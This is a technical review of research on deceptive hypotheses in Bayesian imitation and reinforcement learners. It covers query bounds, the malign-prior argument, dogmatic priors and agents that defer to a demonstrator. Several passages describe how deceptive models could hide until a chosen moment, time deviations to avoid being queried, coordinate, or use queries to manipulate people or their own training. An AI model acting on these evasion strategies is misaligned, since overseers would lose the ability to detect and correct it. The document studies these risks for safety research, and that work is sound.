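Cohen, Hutter and Nanda found only a roundabout proof and do not know whether a better one exists. In the online discussion, Christiano asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. Cohen had not proved that the algorithm could achieve this, but was 75% confident that the limitation was in the proof technique, not the algorithm.

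Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest pre-training as a remedy. The learner begins with a long series of queries, after which the designers treat the posterior weights as the new prior weights. If half of the hypotheses by weight confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the true hypothesis's weight, w, so w can grow exponentially. But if the other hypotheses err one at a time, as in Poland and Hutter's example, w barely grows. Deceptive hypotheses that deviate only after pre-training would not lose any weight relative to the true one.

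The limit is still large even when pre-training succeeds. If pre-training raised w to one half in the travel agency, and the designers then chose α = 0.001, s would still be about 10^12.

Choosing α is also difficult. It has to be lower than w, the weight of the true hypothesis, which the designers must estimate without knowing which hypothesis is true. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for this. An estimate that is too high removes the protection, and one that is far too low leads to many unnecessary queries.

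Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also concede that realizability will often fail. They think it plausible that the learner would still avoid a bad event if the best available approximation of the demonstrator gave that event a low probability, but they have no proof.

Fairness may also fail, because clients might respond differently to an email if they know that software wrote it. A participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* points out that an AI taking an action and a user taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

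Nobody appears to have published a tighter bound for this algorithm. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, still cite the original bound on queries. Other work changes the problem. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) presents a learner whose regret and rate of queries both approach zero, under different assumptions. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study imitation when the expert's feedback is noisy, and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study agents that maximize reward.

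### Whether an imitator can be good enough

Even with much tighter bounds, an imitator could not do much better than its demonstrator. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. But if other methods produce systems with superhuman abilities, developers will have a strong incentive to use those methods instead, and the safety of imitation learning won't protect anyone if they do.

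One response is to let a reinforcement learner, an agent trained to maximize a reward, improve on the imitator within limits. Developers already do something similar when they train a language model to predict text, then train it to earn rewards while limiting its divergence from the original predictor. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that this limit can fail if the predictor is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, even if the demonstrator is completely trustworthy.

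The failure involves hypotheses that resemble deceptive ones. Each hypothesis in the class of all programs has a variant that makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, then predicts whatever actions earn the most reward. If the variant is k bits longer, it has 2^-k of the original's weight, and it keeps that share until the event because the two make the same predictions. The mixture alone would rarely act on the variant, but an agent can follow the variant's predictions while diverging from the mixture by only about k bits in total, however long the mixture has trained.

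Their experiment shows a mild version of this with Mixtral, a language model that is not an explicit mixture. An agent played a teacher and received rewards when the student's replies had a positive tone. The agent was allowed 20 nats of divergence per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and it used much of this early in the conversation to switch to silence. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. The result doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

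Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose limiting the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator's minimum probabilities instead. These minimums never exceed the demonstrator's own probabilities while the true hypothesis is in the top set, so an agent that stays within the budget relative to them also stays within it relative to the demonstrator. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent could consistently do what the demonstrator would do only once in about 22,000 attempts, which could be much better than the demonstrator's usual performance, but it could never do anything that the demonstrator would never do.

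Cohen, Hutter and Nanda expect this to allow "decently-superhuman" performance, but not the best possible. The agent would still have to ask for help at times. Nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently for a system as large as a language model. An ensemble of networks might stand in for the top set, but they hesitate to rely on an ensemble where catastrophes are possible, because it might miss an important hypothesis.

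Another response is Christiano's plan for iterated amplification, in which a person works on hard problems with several copies of the current imitator. The next imitator learns to imitate this whole team, the person then works with copies of the new imitator, and the process repeats. Each new imitator learns from a team more capable than the person alone, so the system could eventually exceed human ability through imitation alone.

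Critics object that errors could accumulate over the stages. Defenders reply that adding stages is like imitating for longer, so a lower α can compensate with limited drawbacks. This works well for actions with probability zero. Over ten stages, the chance that any stage loses its true hypothesis is at most ten times the bound for a single stage.

Theorem 5 helps much less with events that are merely rare. If a single stage requires a probability below exp(-B), the result of the first stage must be that rare before the theorem can limit anything in the second. The original event would then need a probability below about exp(-B × e^(B/3)), and B was 6.2 × 10^19 in the travel agency example.

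Amplification also makes realizability harder to satisfy. For a single human demonstrator, the imitator can be larger than the person it models. At later stages, it has to model a person together with many copies of its predecessor. The person may also have bad judgement or bad intentions, which an accurate imitator would copy.

Some researchers also doubt that imitation can reproduce how people learn over months or years. The theory allows this, because each hypothesis can use the whole history and so could describe a demonstrator who learns. It is less clear whether a practical system could do it, because the system would have to continue a process of discovery beyond anything in its data. This is somewhat like training a network on a record of how a chess program improved up to grandmaster strength, then requiring it to continue that improvement until it plays far better than any human.

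## How many queries deceptive hypotheses could force

A learner that asks a human whenever its hypotheses disagree is practical only if the human has time to answer its queries. When Cohen announced the imitator online in February 2021, Christiano replied with an example in which deceptive hypotheses force about as many queries as there are hypotheses. The debate that followed was mainly about the size of the weight ratio and whether deceptive hypotheses would deviate at different times.

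### One query per hypothesis

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano gives an example with N hypotheses about a deterministic demonstrator. One is true and the other N - 1 are deceptive. The learner faces N decisions, each of which could end in catastrophe. On one decision, all the deceptive hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single deceptive hypothesis fails to predict the correct action, and the rest agree with the true hypothesis.

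At every decision, one hypothesis disagrees with all the others. The dissenter is usually deceptive, but at one decision it is the true hypothesis, and the learner can't tell which decision that is. Always following the majority would therefore lead to a catastrophe, so the learner has to query each time. Most answers eliminate only one deceptive hypothesis, so the learner needs N - 1 queries at worst, and about N/2 on average if the critical decision is equally likely to come at any point.

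If all N hypotheses have equal weight, w is 1/N, so the number of queries grows as 1/w, as in the worst cases of KWIK learning, rather than as log(1/w). Christiano estimated that a correct model of a human probably has a prior weight below 2^(-10^14), which would make 1/w queries infeasible. Cohen agreed that no algorithm could do better in this example, and the bound in Theorem 1 for the imitator is even larger.

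Cohen doubted that real data would look like this, at least at first. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, it would eliminate at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the true one, because they would have predicted something else. While this continued, the number of queries would grow only with log(1/w). Eventually, the surviving rivals might all be able to predict the demonstrator and err only on purpose. From then on, Cohen argued, the number of further queries would depend on the weight ratio rather than on w. Christiano replied that this later phase must come if there are any deceptive hypotheses, and that a useful theorem would have to cover it.

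### Kosoy's query rule

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, sketched a rule whose cost has this form. It assumes two possible answers, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses. The designers must also know two numbers in advance. The deceptive hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so ε/δ is an upper limit on the weight ratio. The learner first discards every hypothesis that weighs less than δ. In each round, it then does the following:

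1. It adds up the prior weights of the hypotheses that have made no error so far. Let p0 be the total for those that predict 0, and p1 the total for those that predict 1.
2. If p0 is greater than p1 + ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts 1, it answers 0.
3. If p1 is greater than p0 + ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts 0, it answers 1.
4. Otherwise, it asks the demonstrator and deletes the hypotheses that were wrong.

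Suppose ε is 0.05. If the totals are 0.60 and 0.38, the learner answers by itself, because the larger total would still win after losing 0.05. If they are 0.50 and 0.48, deceptive hypotheses could have decided the majority, so the learner asks. Whenever it answers by itself, the honest hypotheses alone would have given the same answer.

To count the queries, let P be the total remaining weight. The learner asks only if the two sides differ by at most ε, so neither side is larger than (P + ε)/2. The demonstrator's answer eliminates one side, which leaves at most (P + ε)/2. The amount by which the remaining weight exceeds ε therefore at least halves with each query. After log2(1/ε) queries, this excess is at most ε, and the remaining weight is at most 2ε. Each surviving hypothesis weighs at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ of them are left, and every further query eliminates at least one. The total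 number of queries is therefore at most about

log2(1/ε) + 2ε/δ

Suppose ε is 2^-20 and δ is 2^-30, so the ratio ε/δ is 2^10. The limit is then 20 + 2,048 = 2,068 queries, which a person could answer in about seven months at ten a day. If the limit were 1/δ, it would be about a billion queries. If δ is 2^-120 instead, the ratio is 2^100 and the limit is about 2.5 × 10^30 queries. At a billion answers per second, answering that many would take about 80 trillion years.

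Christiano agreed that the rule settles the matter for deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators whose choices are partly random, he expected the number of queries to be of order (ε/δ)², because deceptive hypotheses could then make small shifts in the probabilities. That would be about a million for a ratio of 2^10 and 10^60 for a ratio of 2^100. He gave no proof, and Cohen was less sure that the deterministic result would extend so easily. Probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum, which is impossible for a sequence of zeros and ones.

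The rule also relies on Kosoy's strong assumption that any predictor without deceptive hypotheses is safe, even if it is sometimes wrong. In an earlier comment, Kosoy called a similar assumption cheating, because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis. Kosoy also acknowledges that ε and δ are hard to determine.

The amount of computation required is another problem. Christiano expects efficient AI systems to run one hypothesis most of the time, in which case the rule would multiply the computation needed for each prediction by about ε/δ. Kosoy replied that a deceptive hypothesis is an efficient algorithm that still considers both itself and the world it is attacking. Christiano pointed out that it needs to consider only a short list of hypotheses, while the learner must search widely enough not to miss the true one.

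A large weight ratio does not by itself imply many queries. Cohen noted that if a single deceptive hypothesis has 2^100 times the weight of the true one, one query is enough to stop it from deviating. Christiano answered that if a deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there should be about 2^100 deceptive programs at most as long as the true one, because anyone could add 100 arbitrary bits to the shorter program. Those bits could be meaningless or could set when the program deviates. Cohen accepted this point.

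### Reasoners inside simple universes

Christiano assigned a significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more. He published one argument for a high ratio in 2016, and Mark Xu developed it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The argument concerns the mixture over all programs, in which a program's weight depends on its length but not on its running time.

The shortest program for a task may work indirectly. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add a command that runs it. The program would then inherit any security flaws of ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours.

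The argument starts with a short program that simulates a universe with simple laws. If the program runs for long enough, intelligent life may evolve there and spread. The inhabitants may discover that their laws are simple and realize that predictors elsewhere give weight to programs that simulate their universe. They then look for a feature of their universe that a short program might read as its output. By controlling this feature, they can reproduce the data that a predictor in another universe has seen, then insert a false prediction at an important decision.

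To estimate how many bytes it takes to describe a universe with intelligent life, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules. The rules take about 6 bytes in the most favourable language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take 8, and a rule for reading the output might take 2, for a total of 16. Xu's full range for such a universe is 10 to 1,000 bytes. By the time of an important decision, the predictor would have seen data containing at least a megabyte of information, so the universe would be a tiny part of any program that fits the data.

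The relative weight of two hypotheses depends only on the difference between their programs' lengths. The manipulators need to save bits somewhere, and Xu suggests two ways. They can ignore every predictor whose programming language makes their universe hard to describe, which might leave between one universe in a million and one in a billion. They can also concentrate on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together these would save about 30 to 40 bits, while even the smallest universe in Xu's range needs 80. The honest hypothesis also has to describe a universe and the place in it where the data originate, so these figures don't show which program is shorter. They are also guesses, and an error of 100 bits would change the ratio of the weights by a factor of 2^100.

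Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later turns malicious does not have to be longer than one that only predicts well, because it contains no instruction to turn malicious. Its inhabitants work out the plan for themselves. Xu also argues that civilizations with different goals would not necessarily cancel each other out, since they may care about different decisions, or each of 100 equally influential civilizations could act with a probability of 1%.

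Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) think a simpler program would outweigh the manipulators. The inhabitants have to choose which worlds to imitate, presumably by sampling from some distribution over important and exploitable worlds. A program could sample from the same distribution without simulating any inhabitants. Specifying the source of the data on Earth would take the same number of bits either way.

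The disagreement is therefore about whether it takes fewer bits to define "important and exploitable world" directly or to simulate a universe in which reasoners work out the definition. Cohen and Hutter add that these reasoners would have to sacrifice a lot without ever learning whether their plan had worked. They also note that Christiano considers the argument possibly, rather than likely, correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

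Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, takes the argument more seriously than before but still doubts its conclusion. Wyeth used to think that if an ideal predictor believes it may be in a simulation, we should believe the same about ourselves, and so there is no attack. Kosoy made a similar point in 2021 and later withdrew it.

Wyeth changed position because the prior of the mixture over all programs does not include the information that the mixture runs on a computer. Under that prior, the data might come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. An honest hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify a sensor attached to a thinking machine. The manipulators' hypothesis can omit most of these bits, because manipulators would simulate only the surroundings of decision makers.

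The manipulators' hypothesis also has to describe their own physics. Wyeth thinks the saving in description length cannot be much larger than the length this adds, because physics that leads to intelligent life already provides a short way to specify intelligence. If so, the ratio from this source would not be enormous.

Wyeth also lists obstacles for the manipulators. They must evolve fairly early, because a very late time may take many bits to specify. They need a great deal of computing power and must care strongly about other universes. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the interventions a simple hypothesis would predict become rare. A predictor that keeps seeing no intervention gradually learns that it is not in such a simulation, but this may take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

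In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader trusts a computable version of the mixture, limited to programs of a certain length and running time, because its total error is bounded. Another replies that such a bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, and offers perhaps $400 for an explanation of how error bounds could rule out deceptive hypotheses.

The question remains unsettled. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on it, including one with a title to the effect that the prior is malign but that this is not a big deal.

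### Whether deception makes a program longer

The weight ratio could also be high without any simulated universes. Christiano imagined a 100-bit gap between trillion-bit models, which is only one part in ten billion of their length. He would be surprised if the shortest honest model and the shortest deceptive one were that close in length, unless a model's skills were almost entirely separate from its values. A gap of 100 bits or more is therefore easy to imagine, but either model could be the shorter one.

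Cohen expected it to favour the honest model. A deceptive model has to compute the truth and then decide when to deviate, so the part that computes the truth should be shorter than the whole. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it can be much shorter than the document they produce. Similarly, a program might generate and then run a detailed model of a human that is longer than the program itself.

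One could respond that an honest program could use the same method the deceptive reasoner uses to generate the model. Christiano considers this step the heart of the problem. If it worked, developers could use the shortest model that fits the data, and deception would need no further solution. Cohen said he mainly expected this to be the case, and that he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

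Cohen also tried a regress argument. Suppose the data come from a true model, but a deceptive model ends up with more weight than the true one. If the data had come from that deceptive model instead, a second deceptive model should end up with more weight than the first, and so on forever. Christiano saw no reason for the pattern to repeat. The first deceptive model gets more weight because it replaces a crude prior with a better one and so finds the truth sooner, and this improvement is available only once.

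In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", gave a simple model in which the gap favours deception. Suppose an honest and a deceptive AI both choose actions by planning towards a goal, with the same planner and the same knowledge. The difference in their lengths is then about

length of the honest goal - length of the deceptive goal

The honest AI's goal must describe everything people want from the system. The deceptive AI can have almost any goal, because it has a reason to behave well during training whatever it wants in the long run. Kosoy objected that this requires the AI to know when training has ended. Kosoy planned to train on artificial worlds drawn from the same prior as the real one, so that there would be no difference to notice. Hubinger thought that hiding the difference from any competitive system was probably impossible.

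In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski (2021) argues that nobody knows how to prove that deceptive hypotheses are longer than honest ones. If the world contains people who plan and pursue goals, even an honest hypothesis must describe planning, and a deceptive one can reuse this description. A short piece of added code may also be enough to make any hypothesis deceptive.

Cohen and Hutter apply the subroutine argument to neural networks that learn to imitate people. A deceptive network needs one part that computes what a human would do, which they call the "subimitator", and another that determines whether to use its output. During training, the network always uses that output, so a constant could replace the second part without changing the network's behavior. They expect training to either make that replacement or repurpose the second part for something more useful.

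This assumes that the two parts are separate, at least in the first case considered. In the earlier discussion, Hubinger had argued that a network might contain only a general procedure for finding and carrying out good strategies. Such a network would work out how to deceive each time it runs and would contain no distinct imitator. Bayesian updating can only shift weight to a simpler hypothesis that makes the same predictions; it cannot repair a hypothesis in the way that training changes a network.

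### Priors that might lower the ratio

If simple universes have an advantage because the mixture rewards short descriptions, a different prior might remove it. Kosoy divides a hypothesis into "physics", which simulates a universe, and "bridge rules", which turn the simulation into the data that the predictor sees. Physics may be short but slow to compute, while bridge rules may be long but fast. Kosoy proposes sampling hypotheses in four steps:

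1. Draw a program from the mixture over all programs.
2. Draw a number n from a simple distribution with a high average.
3. Build a random finite automaton, a very simple kind of machine, with n internal states.
4. Apply this machine to the program's output.

Every hypothesis now has a large allowance for its bridge rules, so a simulated civilization gains little by shortening them. The new prior differs from the old one by at most a constant factor, but Kosoy points out that the original problem also involves a constant factor.

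Christiano had considered a similar prior and found a weakness. A "giant" universe could run every possible computation, and the bridge rules could then select the right one without any penalty in prior probability. Kosoy replied that selection does carry a penalty, because the machine is random. To select a program of k bits, the machine must contain a specific structure with about k states. If it has m states in all, and m is much larger than k, the probability of this is roughly m^-k. With m = 1,000 and k = 100, that is 10^-300, compared with about 10^-30 for a 100-bit program under the ordinary prior.

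Christiano remained worried that any other flaw in the prior, such as a poor choice of programming language, would leave a gap for attackers. Kosoy thinks many flaws would be harmless. If a prior is biased towards a certain kind of universe, attackers who evolved in such universes would tend to share the bias and mostly target universes of the same kind. The bias would then affect ε and δ in much the same way.

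Christiano preferred to make the predictor as good at reasoning as any attacker inside its hypotheses. If an attacker can work out that some decisions matter more and are therefore more likely to appear in simulations, the predictor should work this out too and account for it.

Another option is to penalize slow programs, since simulating a whole civilization takes a long time. One such prior treats each doubling of the running time as one extra bit of length. Demski doubts this is enough. The human brain uses about the same amount of computation for each thing a person says or does, so a penalty harsh enough to exclude humanlike intelligence would exclude every program that keeps producing output. A deceptive program could also spread a long calculation over its whole running time. Some researchers think time limits favour goal-directed programs, because these have a reason to use their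 time well.

### Whether deviations would spread out

Kosoy's limit of 2ε/δ allows for the worst case, in which each query eliminates only one hypothesis. If many deceptive hypotheses deviate at once, one query eliminates them all. With 2^100 equally heavy deceptive hypotheses, about 6,900 queries would be enough if each eliminated 1% of the remaining hypotheses, and about 100 if each eliminated half.

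Cohen gave two reasons to expect such clusters. First, false predictions have much larger effects at some moments than at others, so many deceptive hypotheses would deviate at the same moments. Second, spreading out their deviations would help them as a group by using up the demonstrator's patience, but a hypothesis that deviated at a poor moment and lost its weight would not benefit.

Christiano replied that a moment is a good time to deviate only if the learner is unlikely to query then. If the learner has a 99.99% chance of catching a deviation at the most important moment, a competent deceptive hypothesis would deviate at a less important moment when the risk is lower. Cohen compared the situation to competition between firms, which can drive profits to zero even though every firm would prefer higher prices. But in Christiano's version, firms can sell in many countries, and there are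 more countries than firms. Crowding makes a market less profitable, so some firms will move elsewhere.

Christiano also made this argument for a learner with a limited number of queries. Suppose the learner can make only a billion queries and there are two billion deceptive hypotheses. Among the two billion best opportunities to deviate, there must be some where the learner queries with probability at most one half. Competent hypotheses would find these opportunities, so the expected harm would be at least half the harm possible at the two-billionth-best one. Christiano acknowledged that the argument was not fully formal.

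Cohen objected that the learner doesn't have to decide in advance which moments to guard. It queries when a hypothesis in the top set disagrees with the others, so the deviation itself causes the query. If α, the threshold for the top set, is low enough, no deceptive hypothesis can deviate without causing a query. One could succeed only if others used up the queries first and the operators then relaxed the threshold, and Cohen saw no reason why any of them would deviate first. He also cared about the share of rounds with a query, not the total number of queries, so forcing the deceptive hypotheses to wait could count as success.

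Cohen's argument applies while the learner can query at every disagreement, and Christiano's applies once it has to leave some disagreements unresolved. If the deceptive hypotheses wait as Cohen expects, the learner makes few queries, but the hypotheses keep their weight. The learner would still need someone available to answer, perhaps indefinitely.

Hubinger asked why the deceptive hypotheses could not coordinate. Cohen answered that they act only once and cannot affect one another. Cohen argued that cooperating with everyone would be a bad strategy under any decision theory, because a hypothesis that did not cooperate would benefit from the others' cooperation as much as they did. Hubinger pointed out that the class also contains hypotheses that cooperate even when doing so is a bad strategy. Cohen replied that this behaviour would have to be written into the program, and the extra length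 would reduce its prior weight.

Another participant suggested that deceptive hypotheses might share some goals, so each might rather see another seize control than have the operators end the whole experiment. Cohen thought few would have this preference, because a world that suited one deceptive hypothesis would probably be almost worthless to another with different goals.

### Queries that do harm

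Kosoy's rule assumes that asking is always safe. Demski disputes this, and thinks the risk of asking is probably the decisive objection to what he calls the consensus algorithm, which answers only when all the leading hypotheses agree. As in Taylor's scheme, a deceptive hypothesis can choose when the queries occur. It could make a self-driving car ask for help during an evasive manoeuvre, or force a query when the human is likely to answer badly. Since any query has some effect on the outside world, a hypothesis might also use queries to communicate with people or to manipulate its own training. Christiano had a related worry that many safe AI systems might all stop and wait at the same moment.

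Ideally, the learner would finish making queries before anyone relied on it, but Demski argues that this is impossible in general. If the leading hypotheses are arbitrary programs of up to a given length, the number of disagreements may be limited, but the last one can come extremely late. The best upper bound on when it comes is the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any computable function, so no practical training period is guaranteed to be long enough.

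Demski also doubts that the true hypothesis would stay in the leading group. An exact copy of a person's brain would be one of at least 10^100 candidates, by a deliberately low estimate, and some of the others would predict well by chance. The martingale argument covers this luck only if α is well below the true hypothesis's prior weight. If that weight is 10^-100, the learner might have to compare more than 10^100 hypotheses in every round.

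## Agents whose actions decide what they observe

When a learner acts to earn rewards, its actions determine which hypotheses the data can test, and the bound on a mixture's total error no longer limits how badly the learner performs. For example, an agent that never opens a door gets no evidence about what is behind it, whereas a weather forecaster sees whether it rains regardless of the forecast.

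*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example in which an agent presses one of two buttons in every round. In one possible environment, button a gives a reward of 1, while button b leads to a state where every later reward is 0. In the other environment, the buttons are swapped. A state that causes such a permanent loss is called a trap. Without outside information, no agent can do well in both environments, because its first press may lead to the trap. A predictor watching someone else press a button would learn which environment it is in from one observation.

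Getting information can also take a long time when there are no traps. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes an agent that earns rewards only after it enters the right password, and has to start again after each wrong attempt. With a random 20-bit password, it needs about 500,000 attempts on average. A predictor that saw someone type the password would make at most 20 errors.

### The dogmatic prior

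AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, combines the mixture over all programs with planning. Each hypothesis is a possible environment, which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any sequence of actions. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward according to the mixture.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a badly chosen prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however poor. A policy is a rule that chooses an action after each history. The construction starts with an ordinary mixture ξ, a computable policy π and a small number ε:

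1. Define a hypothesis ν that makes the same predictions as ξ as long as the agent follows π. After any departure from π, ν predicts a reward of 0 forever.
2. Form a new mixture in which ν has 1/ε times the weight of ξ. The share of ν is then 1/(1 + ε).

While the agent follows π, the two parts make identical predictions, so Bayes' rule never changes their shares. Suppose expected future reward lies between 0 and 1. A departure from π has value 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under the new mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows π as long as the expected future reward of π under ξ is more than ε.

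With ε = 0.01, ν has 99% of the weight. Suppose π earns 0.1 per round and another policy would earn 1. The agent never tries the other policy, because it expects at most 0.0099 from it, and so it forgoes 0.9 per round forever. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic because the agent keeps following π, however arbitrary π is, to avoid the punishment it expects for deviating.

The error bound still holds, but only along the history that the agent's own actions produce. In the example, adding ν does not change any prediction on that history. The agent predicts the results of its own actions well, but it can stay wrong forever about what other actions would lead to.

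This gap could let a deceptive hypothesis control an agent without ever losing weight. Its false predictions would concern only actions that the agent avoids, so no observation would count against them. In the example, hypotheses containing the same threat have 100 times the weight of the rest, a difference of less than 7 bits. Participants in the debate about simulated universes considered differences as high as 100 bits.

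Changing the programming language that defines the prior changes the bound for prediction only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any computable policy, some prior makes AIXI's total reward nearly equal to that policy's in every environment. If the agent plans only m rounds ahead, another prior makes it indifferent between all actions. The language that defines this second prior begins each program with m random bits and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, so that every action has the same expected result. Leike and Hutter admit that this language is unnatural, since all its programs are longer than m bits.

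*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to classes that don't contain the mixture itself. It pairs each environment with a modified copy that penalizes departures from π, and puts most of the prior weight on the copies.

Exploration is the usual remedy. In Thompson sampling, the agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this alleviates AIXI's failure to become optimal. But an agent that explores enough to refute every false threat will also test the true ones. According to Kosoy, algorithms with low regret on sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. An agent that must avoid traps needs another source of information, such as a human.

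### A pessimistic agent with a demonstrator

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* plans for the worst case among plausible world models and sometimes lets a demonstrator, whom they call a mentor, choose the action. The designers set a number β between 0 and 1. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world models by posterior weight and selects them from the top until they hold more than β of the total.
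2. It finds the lowest expected reward that any selected model gives to each policy, and picks the policy for which this minimum is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the demonstrator at random from their posteriors, and calculates what the demonstrator would earn in that world.
4. If this exceeds the worst-case value of its own policy by more than a random margin, it makes a query. It also makes a query if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

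Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route or an untried shortcut.

| World model | Posterior weight | Value of the usual route | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Minimum with β = 0.95 | | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Minimum with β = 0.98 | | 0.5 | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the robot considers only the first two models and prefers the shortcut. With β = 0.98, it also has to consider the third, so it prefers the usual route. If the random draw in step 3 gives the demonstrator a value of 0.7 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the chance of a query is 10%.

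Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the true demonstrator are both in their classes. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the demonstrator's and the probability of a query tends to zero.

The demonstrator frees this agent from a dogmatic hypothesis. When the demonstrator departs from π and no disaster follows, the observation refutes the hypothesis's prediction of disaster. The true models never lose all their posterior weight, so the agent continues to draw them in step 3. As long as these models assign the demonstrator a clearly higher value than the agent's own worst case, the agent keeps asking the demonstrator for help and learns what the demonstrator's actions lead to.

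The demonstrator's data never refute models that predict bad outcomes only from actions the demonstrator never takes, and the safety theorem relies on this. Let E be an event that has never happened. A variant of the true world model makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The data before E cannot distinguish the two models, so the variant keeps a fixed share of the true model's weight. If β is high enough, the variant is always among the selected models. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either chooses a better action or makes a query.

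The martingale argument turns this into a number. If the variant has prior weight v, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 - β) / v

The designers do not have to think of E, as long as their class of models includes the variant. Cohen and Hutter ensure that it does by admitting all programs within certain limits on time and memory.

Suppose the true model takes 20 bits to describe and the variant takes 30 more, so that v is 2^-50. To keep the risk below 1%, 1 - β must be about 9 × 10^-18, and the agent has to consider nearly every model in its class. If a long period of demonstrations first raised the true model's weight to one half, 1 - β could be about 5 × 10^-12.

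The theorem applies whether a new event is good or bad, so an agent this cautious would also avoid causing a beneficial event for the first time. Once E has happened, the theorem gives no protection against it happening again.

The agent can also make an event likely and leave the last step to the demonstrator. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the demonstrator chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. An observer who tests the sequence for bias will therefore almost surely become 99% certain that the coin is unfair, which would rarely happen if the demonstrator made every choice. The precedent theorem permits this outcome because the demonstrator's toss can be the one that brings the observer to 99% certainty. Preventing a catastrophe therefore requires a demonstrator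 who avoids it both in familiar circumstances and in those the agent has brought about.

None of the performance results gives a rate. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bound for agents in general environments, except the bound on prediction along the agent's own history. Their agent is also intractable unless the model class is very simple.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy obtains a finite bound by restricting the class of hypotheses. The agent has N hypotheses with equal prior weight, each combining a model of the environment with a model of the demonstrator, whom Kosoy calls an advisor. The environments are Markov decision processes with finitely many states, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent can act by itself or query the demonstrator, who then acts while the agent sees what happens.

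The demonstrator has to be "ε-sane", which involves two conditions in every state:

- The demonstrator never takes an action that destroys long-term value, such as entering a trap.
- The demonstrator takes some long-term optimal action with a probability of more than ε.

According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the theory required the optimal action to be the demonstrator's most likely choice, which is a much stronger condition. A merely sane demonstrator can be quite incompetent. If there are no traps, even one who acts at random qualifies as sane for a small enough ε, so an agent that always made queries could perform very badly.

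The algorithm adds a safety check to Thompson sampling. It draws a hypothesis, follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for a fixed number of rounds and then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the demonstrator a positive chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the action is safe, because a sane demonstrator would never take an unsafe one. If not, the agent makes a query. The algorithm permanently discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η. By the martingale argument, it discards the true hypothesis with probability at most ηN.

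In the two-button example, one hypothesis predicts that the demonstrator presses only a, and the other predicts only b. Neither button passes the check, so the agent asks the demonstrator, who presses a. This rules out the second hypothesis, so the agent never has to ask again.

Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one round later counts γ times as much. The agent's planning horizon is then roughly 1/(1 - γ) rounds. With regret on a scale from 0 to 1, Kosoy proves that for a long enough horizon, it is at most of order

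N^(3/2) × [(1 - γ) × ln N × (1/ε + A) × (t + 1)]^(1/4)

A is the number of actions, and t measures how bad a non-fatal error can be. The number of queries grows as the fourth root of the horizon. A horizon 16 times as long doubles the number of queries and halves the limit on regret.

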